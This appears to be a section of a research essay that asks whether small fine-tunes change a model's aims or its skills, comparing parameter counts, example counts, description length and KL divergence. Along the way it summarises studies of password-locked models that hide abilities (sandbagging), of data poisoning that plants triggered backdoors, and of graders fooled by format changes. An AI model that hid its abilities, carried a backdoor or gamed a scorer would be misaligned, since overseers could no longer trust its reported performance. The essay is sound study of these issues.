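Which of these explanations is right matters little for the separability argument. Premise 4 is that a small change could not have rebuilt a model's competence around new aims. Yet training just 13 numbers seems to have raised a measured skill, and by a good deal on the harder tests. If a low count of trained parameters were a sign that only the aims had changed, we would have to classify this fine-tune as a change of aims, which is plainly wrong.

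As with rank, a defender of the argument can answer that training only brought out maths the model already knew. But the malicious persona may also have come from pre-training. On this reading, a low count shows that the starting model already contained most of what the behaviour needed, whether the behaviour reflects a skill or an aim. Li and colleagues' results with random labels support this, since the count was high there because the network had to store arbitrary facts.

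Like rank, the number of trained parameters doesn't measure how strong the change is, so a low count doesn't limit the damage. Multiplying the values of TinyLoRA's 13 trained parameters by a million would almost certainly make the model produce nonsense, but the count would still be 13.

A rough comparison between changes to aims and changes to skills even counts against the argument, though the comparison isn't fair. The smallest add-on that made a model broadly misaligned was a single rank-1 adapter, which has thousands of trained parameters. The change that made Qwen better at maths had hundreds of times fewer. But the misalignment researchers weren't trying to minimise the count, and TinyLoRA might well produce misalignment with far fewer. A fair comparison would use the same starting model and the same projection, and both kinds of change would close the same share of the gap.

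So far, work that uses these methods to change behavior has focused on changes close to style. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies TinyLoRA to a robot-control model and trains between a handful and a few hundred parameters to adjust how high the robot holds an object while carrying it. This adjustment doesn't change where the robot is trying to put the object.

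## The number of training examples

Morris and colleagues trained only 13 numbers, but they used 7,500 maths problems, which is an ordinary amount for a fine-tune. Other researchers have cut the number of examples instead, in one case to a single problem. The number of examples is the measure that best suits premise 4, because the premise compares the vast amount of text used in pre-training with the very little used in the intervention.

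### What an example count leaves out

An example can be almost any length. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples that came to about 750,000 tokens. The answers from wikiHow averaged 1,811 tokens and those from a collection of language tasks averaged 92, but each counts as one example. Joining all 1,000 into one document would reduce the count to 1 without removing any text.

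The model may also go through the same examples many times. LIMA's training ran for 15 passes, and Zhou and colleagues picked a version saved between the fifth and tenth, after the model had processed between 3.75 and 7.5 million tokens. The learning rate also matters, since even a million examples would change nothing if it were zero.

The count also doesn't reflect what the starting model already predicts. If the model gives the next token in an example a probability of p, the gradient on that token's score has size 1 − p, which is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.99 when p is 0.01. Adam rescales gradients afterwards, so this size is a better guide to how much the model can learn from an example than to how far the weights will move.

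### LIMA and its critics

LIMA started from the base model LLaMa 65B. Most of its training examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and Zhou and colleagues wrote 200. Crowd workers compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of other chatbots. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4 and 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback.

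Those competing models are from April 2023 and long out of date. The comparison with Alpaca 65B remains more useful, because Alpaca was the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, and people tended to prefer LIMA. Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their "superficial alignment hypothesis", that alignment mostly teaches a model which format to use with users.

But people's preferences between chat answers are a poor test of capability. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and separately on 1,000 maths problems from GSM8K. The first model got 14.7% of GSM8K's test problems right and the second got 46.5%. They then had GPT-4o compare the two models' answers using LIMA's own judging prompt, and it picked the first model's 84.4% of the time and the second's 0.24% of the time.

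They also varied the number of examples, up to 10,000 where they had that many, for several models and four kinds of task. The score P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b),

where b is a constant fitted to each case. If b were 5, for instance, doubling the data would raise the score by about 15%, and doubling the score would take 32 times as much data. The curve can't continue forever, since scores stop at 100%, but it hadn't flattened at 1,000 examples. Mistakes of format mostly stopped improving after about 100 examples, while mistakes of reasoning kept falling.

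Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is at best an over-simplification. The rising scores show that 1,000 examples aren't enough for every purpose, but they don't establish that the extra examples taught new abilities, because a model could also need many examples to learn to use an existing ability reliably. Vergara-Browne and colleagues complain that critics have exploited the hypothesis's undefined terms, and "capability" seems to be one of them here.

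Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples showed the model declining harmful requests, in part or in full. The trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. The 13 examples may not account for all of the safe responses, since the other 987 also showed the model how a polite assistant writes.

### Reinforcement learning on a single problem

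*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has the lowest count: it trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one maths problem, with a reward for the correct final answer. The model's score on the MATH500 test rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six maths tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems instead gave 73.6% and 35.9% respectively.

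Another problem that worked nearly as well is to find the speed of the wind pressing on a sail. The starting model could usually do everything except the last step, the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.699. In 57.8% of 128 attempts, it answered 12.7 or 12.70. It gave the answer in the key, 12.8, in 6.3% of them. Training therefore rewarded the model for a slightly less accurate answer, but its maths scores still doubled.

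Training on one example can still involve a great deal of training. Each step used 128 copies of the problem with 8 attempts at each, or 1,024 attempts in all. The wind problem produced its best MATH500 score after 1,860 steps, or about 1.9 million attempts. Wang and colleagues had also trained a model on all 1,209 problems beforehand to rank them. That ranking wasn't essential, though, because most of the other problems they tried raised the MATH500 score by 28 points or more.

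They ran several comparisons that help explain the gain. These are the results for the wind problem, with the full set of problems in the last row:

| Intervention | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| Problem and a solution placed in the prompt | 59.0% | 25.5% |
| Training for varied output, with no reward | 63.4% | 25.0% |
| Reward for a readable final answer, right or wrong | 65.4% | 29.2% |
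| Reward for the correct answer | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| Reward for the correct answer, 1,209 problems | 73.6% | 35.9% |

Rewarding any readable answer produced about 80% of the MATH500 gain and two-thirds of the average gain. The starting model put a final answer in the required box only 60% of the time on MATH500, and up to about 40% of its responses ended in repetition.

A scoring program that checks only the box can count a change of format as better maths. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes this problem in other models trained with reinforcement learning, including one whose score from such a program rose by 30.6 points on 500 science questions. Wang and colleagues checked for it by having a second language model look for correct answers anywhere in the response. Scored this way, the model still rose from 35.8% before training to 74.6% after, so it was giving more correct answers. Probably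 it had often failed to finish its responses, and training fixed that.

The method improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct much less, raising its six-test average from 17.5% to 19.0%. Training on the full set of problems raised the average only to 19.8%, so the small gain isn't mainly due to using one problem.

Later work has tried to explain why Qwen models respond so strongly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarises experiments in which even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. One possible explanation is that the test problems were in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that Qwen's starting scores are probably too low,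 because the standard chat format makes the model perform worse before it is trained with rewards.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, argue that random rewards can raise a model's score without contamination. They measured how familiar a model was with a task by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten has a pass@16 of about 81%, so the measure picks up abilities that a single attempt usually misses. On a set of puzzles with no sign of leakage but a high pass@k, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 27.2% to 53.6%. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks where its pass@k was weaker, random rewards lowered the score from 45.2% to 32.7%, while correct rewards raised it to 62.7%. They also conclude that training with a single example works well mainly where the model is already strong.

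The cause of the random-reward results is still unsettled, but the starting model matters. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of a model trained on identical attempts with identical random rewards, yet changed by different amounts. The number of examples was the same for both, so it could not have predicted the difference.

### Abilities hidden behind a password

With Qwen, researchers have to infer what the model could already do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding the ability themselves. They trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they fine-tuned the locked model on good answers to prompts without the password and measured how much of its ability came back.

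For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than 4. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a long answer gives the model more information than a single letter does and is harder to memorise. They got the best results by training on the few demonstrations many times, so here too the number of examples understates the amount of training.

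Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also unlocked the model's ability to solve other kinds, sometimes even those locked behind a different password. This resembles emergent misalignment, except that competence spreads instead of misalignment.

Training on a few examples does not always recover a hidden ability. Poor demonstrations recovered less, however many there were. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning recovered little of the hidden ability in two locked Mistral models, and that results varied widely between runs, although other methods recovered most of it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports more success from fine-tuning eleven locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and equal success from another method. So a model may still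 have an ability that a few examples fail to recover.

### The information in a demonstration and in a reward

Morris and colleagues quantify the idea that some examples give a model more information than others. They measure the information in a demonstration as the number of bits needed to encode it using the model's own predictions. A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so every token adds to the total unless its probability is 1.

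In an invented example, a solution has 150 tokens. The model gives 139 of them a probability of 0.9, so each carries 0.15 bits, for a total of 21. Ten more are arbitrary choices of wording with a probability of 0.1, so each carries 3.3 bits, for a total of 33. The last token is the answer, which has a probability of 0.5 and carries 1 bit. The solution therefore contains about 55 bits, only one of which comes from the answer. Some of the others may concern the method of solution, but no label marks which bits matter, so SFT trains the model on all of them.

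In reinforcement learning, the model writes the attempts itself, so on this account the only new information is in the scores. With k attempts and a pass-or-fail reward, that is at most

k × H(q), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

and q is the chance of passing. H(q) is never more than 1, so the limit is k bits per prompt. Morris and colleagues used four attempts per problem on GSM8K. If the model passes half the time, the four scores carry 4 bits. If it passes 90% of the time, they carry about 1.9, and if it always passes or always fails, they carry none.

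Those few bits record only whether the answer was right. Over many attempts, training reinforces features that go with correct answers, while the effects of irrelevant wording tend to cancel out. Morris and colleagues propose that this is why reinforcement learning worked with so few trained numbers when SFT did not. This is a hypothesis, but it fits their results.

It also shows that the number of examples is a poor measure of how much information the wind problem can supply. If 6.3% of attempts give the answer 12.8, each score carries about 0.34 bits of information, so the first step alone could supply up to about 350 bits from this one example. After fewer than 100 steps, the model nearly always passed and the scores carried almost no information, yet its test results kept improving.

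That late improvement is hard to reconcile with the argument, and so are the gains from random rewards, which carry no information about correctness. Part of the explanation may be that the prompts also carry information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* found that the effect of random-reward training depended on what was in the input. A maths problem can prompt the model to do maths, and training can then make that behaviour more common whether or not anyone marks the answers. The limit of k bits applies to the information the model can get from the scores, and a model may need very little information to change a lot.

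### When a few examples teach something new

A few examples can produce a behaviour that a pre-trained model didn't already have. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how malicious documents in training data can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a specific trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, they found that a near-constant number of documents was enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning.

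The intervention's share of the training data was therefore over 20 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, but the effect was similar. Premise 4 relies on this kind of ratio to compare the intervention with pre-training, and here the ratio did not predict the intervention's effect.

The link between the trigger and the behaviour was also new to the model, since nothing in the clean data would have taught it. So a small number of examples can mean either that there was little to learn or that the model had already learnt most of it. But such a link is far simpler than an ability such as solving maths problems, and a backdoor leaves most of the model's behaviour unchanged.

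### Skills need as few examples as conduct

When a broad change takes few examples, prior learning is the more likely explanation. The locked models are the clearest case, because Greenblatt and colleagues knew the ability was there, and one demonstration could restore most of it. The maths results also support this explanation, since training on a single problem helped most in models that could already solve such problems some of the time. The same is probably true of conduct, if the characters a model can imitate also come from pre-training.

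Counting examples therefore gives no reason to think that aims are easier to change than skills. A direct test would be to choose an aim and a skill equally unfamiliar to the starting model, then count how many examples of similar length it takes to teach each.

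## Description length

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify an intervention to someone who has the starting model. It accounts for how long each training example is and how much of it the model could already predict. It can also measure add-ons and prompts.

### From strings to tasks

In 1965 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed measuring the complexity of a string of symbols y by the length of the shortest program that prints it:

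C(y) = min { len(P) : P prints y }.

A one-line program can print a million zeros, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't fit language models directly, because it concerns a single string and demands a perfect copy. A model has to handle any number of inputs, and getting 90% of them right may take far less information than getting all of them right. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore define the complexity of a task. A task T consists of the possible inputs and outputs, how often each input comes up, and a rule for scoring the outputs. Its complexity at score δ is

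C(T, δ) = min { len(P) : P scores at least δ on T },

and its complexity given a model with weights θ is

C(T, δ | θ) = min { len(P) : P, with access to θ, scores at least δ on T }.

A program that must score 90% on school maths without a model has to contain everything it needs to understand the questions and work out the answers. With access to a good model, it may need little more than the code to load the model and give it the questions. The shortest program that reaches the target can't get shorter if the target is raised. Because a program can ignore the model, having access to one can't make the shortest program longer.

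In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that C(T, δ) is high for many useful tasks, while C(T, δ | θ) is low when θ is a pre-trained model. This answers part of Raghavendra and colleagues' objection that scores keep rising well beyond 1,000 examples, because reaching 70% can require only a short description even if reaching 95% requires a long one.

### Why every figure is an upper bound

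No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, then a program perhaps a few thousand bits long could go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity of more than a million bits. But that program would be a description of the string, so the string's complexity would be a few thousand bits at most. Task complexity is uncomputable too, since printing a given string is one possible task.

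Researchers can find a program that reaches the target score and measure its length. The true complexity is at most that length, but may be much smaller. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to find shorter programs by combining a little training data with a few trained numbers, but failed. They say it's unclear whether their existing programs were close to the shortest possible or the combination was a poor idea. Ordinary zip compression would also have made the models' weight files about a fifth smaller, but they left it out because it slowed the experiments.

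This is awkward for premise 4 of the argument for separability, which treats aims as easy to change and competence as hard to rebuild. An upper bound on description length can show that a change has a short description, but not that it requires a long one, because a shorter program may exist even if many searches have failed to find it.

The lengths also depend on the programming language. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another if you add an interpreter, so switching languages changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. This hardly matters for a program of a billion bits, but the interpreter could be longer than a program of a few thousand bits. If two interventions take a few thousand bits each, the language could therefore determine which has the shorter description.

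Vergara-Browne and colleagues chose Python and did not count any of its libraries towards the description length. They point out that someone could abuse this rule by hiding a whole program in a library and importing it. The most specialised library they used was one for compressing text with a language model.

### Examples, add-ons and prompts on one scale

To put different interventions on one scale, Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote each of them as a Python script plus a data file:

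- Training data: the file holds compressed examples. The program decompresses a batch, trains the model on it and goes on to the next.
- Add-on: the file holds the trained numbers, usually at 16 bits each.
- Prompt: the file holds the compressed prompt, which the program puts in front of every question.

The compression uses the model's own predictions, so predictable text adds almost nothing to the length. The length includes only the finished program, not the work of finding it or any computing it does when it runs.

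Without adaptation, the three pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on the GSM8K maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. A program roughly 275 times as long, at about 1.2 million bits, raised it to 78.4%, and even longer programs brought no substantial improvement. In translation from English to French, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Prompts generally gave the best results among the shortest programs, small sets of training examples among medium ones, and add-ons among the longest.

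The script makes up much of a very short program. The prompting script takes 3,704 bits, so if the 4,358-bit program used a prompt, the compressed prompt took only about 650 bits. The script that runs the model with an empty prompt takes 2,952 bits, so on this scale leaving the model unchanged takes about 3,000 bits rather than zero.

The result depends heavily on the starting model. None of the methods got a randomly initialized Olmo3-7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. The pre-trained version needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score of 67.6%. The post-trained version, which had been trained further to turn it into an assistant, gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits.

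Vergara-Browne and colleagues caution that post-training had included the training data for GSM8K and for their test of instruction following, which could explain part of the drop. To separate the two effects, they also tested translation and e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but they present those results only as graphs.

Either way, the 5 million bits are now in the starting model, along with whatever else Olmo3 learned from about 45 billion tokens of post-training, and description length no longer includes them. A short prompt that redirects an assistant may therefore be better evidence of what the model learned in post-training than of what it learned in pre-training. In post-training, a model learns to take its task from the prompt, much as the route-finding program takes its destination as an input.

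For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reaching the best GSM8K score after pre-training took a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of all the model's weights at 16 bits each. The program therefore probably stored a complete new set of weights. Such a bound is of very little use, because storing new weights can produce any behaviour the network is capable of.

### One bit per weight is still too many

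Liu and colleagues (2024) compressed the difference between a fine-tuned model and its starting model to about one bit per weight, with little loss in performance. They took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little information.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the training data often gives a much shorter description. For SmolLM3, one bit per weight comes to 3 billion bits, while their largest training set comes to about 30 million. Anyone with the starting model could use the data and the training script to rerun the fine-tune, so 30 million bits plus the script are enough. By the paper's own figures, the one-bit results overstate roughly a hundredfold how much information fine-tuning adds, although the paper says they "understate" it.

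### Excess description length

The length of the training data still isn't a good measure of what the model learned from it, because some of its bits are noise and some repeat earlier ones. Donoway and colleagues try to isolate the useful part with a quantity they call excess description length (EDL).

Description length can be explained with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of the starting model and the same training procedure. Alice has a set of questions with their answers (the labels), and Bob has only the questions. Alice compresses the first answer using the model's predictions and sends it to Bob. Both then train their copies on that answer, so the copies stay identical. Alice uses the updated model to compress the next answer, and they repeat the process. As the model improves, the answers take fewer bits to send.

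By the end, Alice has sent everything Bob needs to reproduce her fine-tune. Some of the bits she sent would have been necessary even with the finished model, because it still can't predict every answer. EDL subtracts those:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L.

Here ℓᵢ is the number of bits needed to encode the i-th answer using the model as it was just before training on that answer. L is the final model's average number of bits per answer on new questions from the same source.

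Take a task where each question has eight possible answers. A model that knows nothing about the task gives each answer a probability of 1/8, so an answer costs 3 bits. There are three ways the task might work:

- One rule: the model already knows eight rules, exactly one of which is right. The rules all disagree on every question, so one example identifies the right rule, and after that every answer costs 0 bits.
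- Eight facts: there are eight different questions with unrelated answers. The model learns each answer when it first sees it and can't work out the others.
- Random answers: someone picks every answer at random, so there is nothing to learn.

Suppose the training data covers the eight facts once each before repeating any, and the test asks all eight equally often. After four examples, Alice has sent 4 × 3 = 12 bits. The model knows half the facts, so a new answer costs 1.5 bits on average, and EDL is 12 − 4 × 1.5 = 6 bits. The other values follow in the same way, with the EDL per example in brackets:

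| Examples | One rule | Eight facts | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (3) | 0.4 (0.4) | 0 |
| 2 | 3 (1.5) | 1.5 (0.75) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 (0.75) | 6 (1.5) | 0 |
| 8 | 3 (0.4) | 24 (3) | 0 |
| 16 | 3 (0.2) | 24 (1.5) | 0 |

The rule model and the fact model start with the same test results and finish with the same perfect score. But the fact model learned eight times as much information, because it had to learn the answers, while the rule model only had to learn which of its rules to use.

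This is the difference between teaching and elicitation, which Donoway and colleagues tell apart by the patterns in the table. In elicitation, EDL per example falls from the start, and the total is small relative to the improvement. In teaching, the total is large, and EDL per example may rise at first because each new piece makes the others more useful. If the eight facts came up at random instead of in turn, EDL per example would peak after roughly 14 examples.

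Another sign is how much information an add-on can absorb before it does worse than full fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues put the limit at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation and above 1 bit for teaching. They report these limits as observations and leave the theory behind them as an open question.

The researchers also changed what a model knew beforehand. When they first taught it the underlying skill, multiplication, a task that had looked like teaching looked like elicitation instead, and the information needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This is better evidence than the curves alone, because they knew what the model had learned. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example can unlock a large share of a model's best performance. Its tasks include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following.

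A yes-or-no answer can supply at most one bit, on average, about which rule is right, because it can't supply more information on average than it contains. Donoway and colleagues' theoretical claim that it can average many bits is therefore wrong as stated. A single surprising answer can supply many bits. If only one of eight rules predicts "yes", then a "yes" identifies the rule and supplies 3 bits. But "yes" comes up only one time in eight, and the average over both answers is 0.54 bits. The explanation of elicitation still holds, because a model that learns which rule to use can apply it to every later question.

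EDL has other limits. It depends on the training procedure, since a model trained with a lower learning rate improves more slowly and the early answers take more bits to send. Learning the answer format can produce a burst of EDL early in training that is unrelated to ability, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. Their analysis covers supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning.

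EDL is also a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Li and colleagues' network needed 190,000 trained numbers to memorise random labels, but the EDL of random labels is about zero because nothing in them helps with new examples. Rare behaviour also has little effect on EDL. A rule that saves 1 bit per answer on 1% of the test questions improves the average by only 0.01 bits, so a fine-tune that made a model behave badly in 1% of situations could have a very low EDL.

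### Sizes in bits

The table compares some interventions by the size of their contents, leaving out the code that applies them:

| Intervention | Contents | Size in bits |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLoRA add-on | 13 numbers | 208 |
| Prompt of 100 tokens, uncompressed | 100 choices from about 128,000 tokens | about 1,700 |
| Rank-1 add-on for one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix | 8,192 numbers | about 131,000 |
| Rank-1 add-on for every matrix in Llama-3.1-8B | about 3 million numbers | about 48 million |
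| Complete new weights for an 8-billion-parameter model | 8 billion numbers | 128 billion |

Each stored number takes 16 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, because 2 to the power of 17 is 131,072.

The prompt's actual description length is shorter because English is predictable. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), a paper that uses description length to estimate overfitting, counts English at about 1 bit per character. A hundred tokens of ordinary English are about 400 characters, so the prompt would take around 400 bits.

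The 208 bits for TinyLoRA cover only the 13 numbers set by training, which are a small part of the full description. To turn those numbers into changes to 196 weight matrices, the program also needs the two strongest patterns in each matrix and a set of fixed random numbers. It can compute the patterns from the starting model, which adds no bits beyond the code. If each matrix has its own random 2-by-2 grid, writing out all the grids would take about 12,500 bits, but the program can regenerate them from a short seed. The code itself probably takes thousands of bits, since Vergara-Browne and colleagues' scripts ranged from about 2,000 to 8,400 bits.

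Counting the code also prevents a whole fine-tune from being called small just because a single trained number can reproduce it. The program has to contain the training direction, which is billions of numbers, so its description length is huge.

Measuring size in bits can also favour a different design from counting trained numbers. Morris and colleagues found that for very small add-ons, 32-bit numbers gave better results than twice as many 16-bit numbers, which take up the same total size. They also found that larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get within 5% of the performance of full fine-tuning. They suggest that a handful may be enough for models with trillions of weights, though the largest models they tested were far smaller.

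For bigger add-ons, the file size is a very loose upper bound. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) estimated that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If that held for add-ons, an add-on with 3 million parameters could store about 6 million bits of facts, an eighth of its file size. That's a guess, because the estimate is for whole models that learned facts such as the capitals of countries.

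### What a short description can hide

Description length works well in cases where the other measures fail. Merging an add-on into the weights doesn't affect the length, because the program being measured can do the merging. Shuffling the hidden units adds nothing to the task version of the measure, because the unshuffled model already gets the same score.

Description length is not a reliable measure of damage. Picking out one weight among 7 billion takes about 33 bits, so a very short program can ruin the model by setting a super weight to zero. Another short program could add random noise to every weight.

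Description length also doesn't measure computation, and this omission matters more for premise 4. A short chess program could contain the rules and a search through every possible game. With enough time it would play perfectly without any pre-trained model, though nobody could wait for it to finish. Low complexity therefore doesn't mean that a task is easy, or that the skill was there at the start.

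Thinking Machines estimated that the rewards used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning contained under 5.3 million bits of information, at most one for each of its 5.3 million attempts. Such a small number doesn't by itself show that reinforcement learning can only bring out behaviour the base model already has, although *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes people arguing this from similar figures.

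Someone with the starting model could, in principle, repeat Wang and colleagues' run of 1.9 million attempts at the single wind problem using only the problem, the answer key, the training script and a random seed. They wouldn't need a list of the rewards, because the script can compute them. This description might be only a few thousand bits long, but running it involves a great deal of training, which could build something new. The evidence that this run mostly brought out maths the model already knew comes from other experiments, such as those showing gains from rewarding answers for their format alone.

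A short prompt is different, because no training happens when the program runs. The same is true when the program only adds 13 finished numbers to the model. Almost everything the adapted model can do must then come from the starting weights, because a short program that does little computation can't add much else. So a short description can support premise 4 if the program also does little computation. But the programs that improved the models' maths were also short and did little computation, so this support doesn't distinguish aims from skills.

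### What it would take to price an aim

None of these studies measured the description length of an aim. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' three tasks all tested skills, and even their test of instruction following used rules such as writing only in lower case. They also suggest using the measure to judge how much easier a released model makes some dangerous task, but performing such a task is also a capability. Donoway and colleagues tested arithmetic and reasoning.

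The definition extends to aims easily enough. Let A be an aim, δ the score required on a test for that aim, and κ the score required on tests of competence. The price of the aim is

C(A, δ, κ | θ) is the length of the shortest program P that, with access to θ, scores at least δ for the aim A and at least κ for competence.

Without the condition on competence, a short program that wrecked the model might count as changing its aims. Scoring the aim is the difficult part because there is no answer key.

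Questionnaires aren't enough to show how much a model has changed. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a model that agreed with narcissistic statements about as often as before, although the character of its responses had changed completely. In one of its comparisons, scores in 135 categories of a persona questionnaire moved by only 0.015 on average, and the size of a category's change was almost unrelated to how clearly the models' responses differed.

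A better test would vary the situations and check the outcomes. Suppose the aim is to keep one warehouse full in a simulated supply network. Each test situation could come in two versions, one where only the northern road reaches the warehouse and one where only the southern road does. The model would pass if it sent the goods by the right road in both. A model that had only learned to use the northern road would fail, and one that picked at random would pass a quarter of the time.

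The same situations can test competence. The researcher tells the model to fill this warehouse, then a different one. If it can do both, inability doesn't explain its failure to fill the first warehouse unprompted. If it can't, a low aim score could mean that the model lacks either the aim or the skill.

Some of the situations should be far from anything in the training data. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how often fine-tuned models showed a trained persona inside and outside the subject of their training. After they converted the percentages to positions on a bell curve, the two rates fell roughly on the same straight line for Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. Training only the later layers gave less unsafe behaviour outside the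 subject for the same amount inside it. A short description length for narrow bad behaviour therefore isn't the description length of a broad aim, and the difference between them depends partly on which layers the intervention changes.

The competence tests need to include the model's skill at playing characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning may both replace the assistant's character with a darker one and damage the mechanism that keeps the model's characters distinct and coherent. If we counted only alarming answers, we would mistake this damage for a new aim.

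Testers need to decide in advance how to treat prompts. An assistant told to keep the warehouse full may pass every test while aiming only to follow instructions, just as people would make paperclips if an alien paid them to. The test could include situations where a later message cancels the instruction, or where a false report would satisfy the person who gave the instruction. Whether a model that stops when told ever had the aim of keeping the warehouse full depends partly on how we define having an aim.

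Researchers should also measure how many bits it takes to give each aim to both the pre-trained and the post-trained model, because post-training may already have supplied most of what the aim requires. Measuring how many bits it takes to switch between aims would be even more informative. Suppose a program gives the model one aim out of 1,024, and changing only about ten bits of the program gives it any of the others without reducing its competence. The model would then have a general way of taking on aims, at least for the aims on that list. If every new aim needed a new program of a million bits, researchers could infer little about the other aims from a short program for the first.

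## How far behaviour moves

Since a very short program can ruin a model, description length is a poor guide to how far a change moves the model's behaviour. To measure that movement directly, you can give the same prompts to the original model and the changed one, then compare the probabilities they assign to each possible answer. The result doesn't depend on how the weights are arranged, so shuffling the hidden units counts as no change. This method also works when the change is an added prompt, if you treat that prompt as part of the changed model.

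### Forward KL, reverse KL and total variation

Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives the answer y to some prompt, and π(y) for the probability that the changed model gives it. Three common distances between them are:

- Forward KL: KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) ln(π₀(y)/π(y))
- Reverse KL: KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))
- Total variation: ½ Σ |π₀(y) − π(y)|

KL computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Forward KL is the average number of extra nats needed to encode the starting model's answers using the changed model's predictions. Total variation, which runs from 0 to 1, is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give any single event, such as the answer being correct.

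Suppose the starting model gives a polite reply 99% of the time and a rude one 1% of the time. If the changed model gives each half the time, forward KL is

0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5) = 0.64 nats.

Other cases work the same way:

| Rude replies after the change | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 | 0.49 |
| 0% | infinite | 0.01 | 0.01 |

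Forward KL is large when the changed model rules out something the starting model used to do, while reverse KL is large when the changed model often does something the starting model rarely did. Language models almost never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so in practice both are finite.

Divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer. A model that moves by 0.01 nats per token moves by 5 nats over a 500-token answer, so figures from different papers can differ by a factor of hundreds just because one is per token and the other is per answer.

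KL also depends on which prompts you use, because it is an average over them. Suppose a fine-tune shifts a model's answers by 2 nats when the question is in French and leaves its other answers unchanged. The average is 1 nat if half the test prompts are in French, 0.02 if one in a hundred is, and zero if none are. The same applies when developers use KL as a penalty to keep a model close to the original. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) points out that a penalty computed on translation data does not constrain the model's behaviour on other prompts.

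### Learning new tasks at the expense of old ones

The best-known evidence that this sort of movement matters comes from Shenfeld and colleagues, who studied why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on maths problems, chemistry questions and calling software tools, and trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can.

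In the RL runs, the reward depended only on success or failure, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. For SFT, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 wrote the example solutions to the maths problems, and GPT-4o wrote those for chemistry. The researchers measured forgetting on six unrelated tests, covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. For the robot, they measured it on opening and closing drawers.

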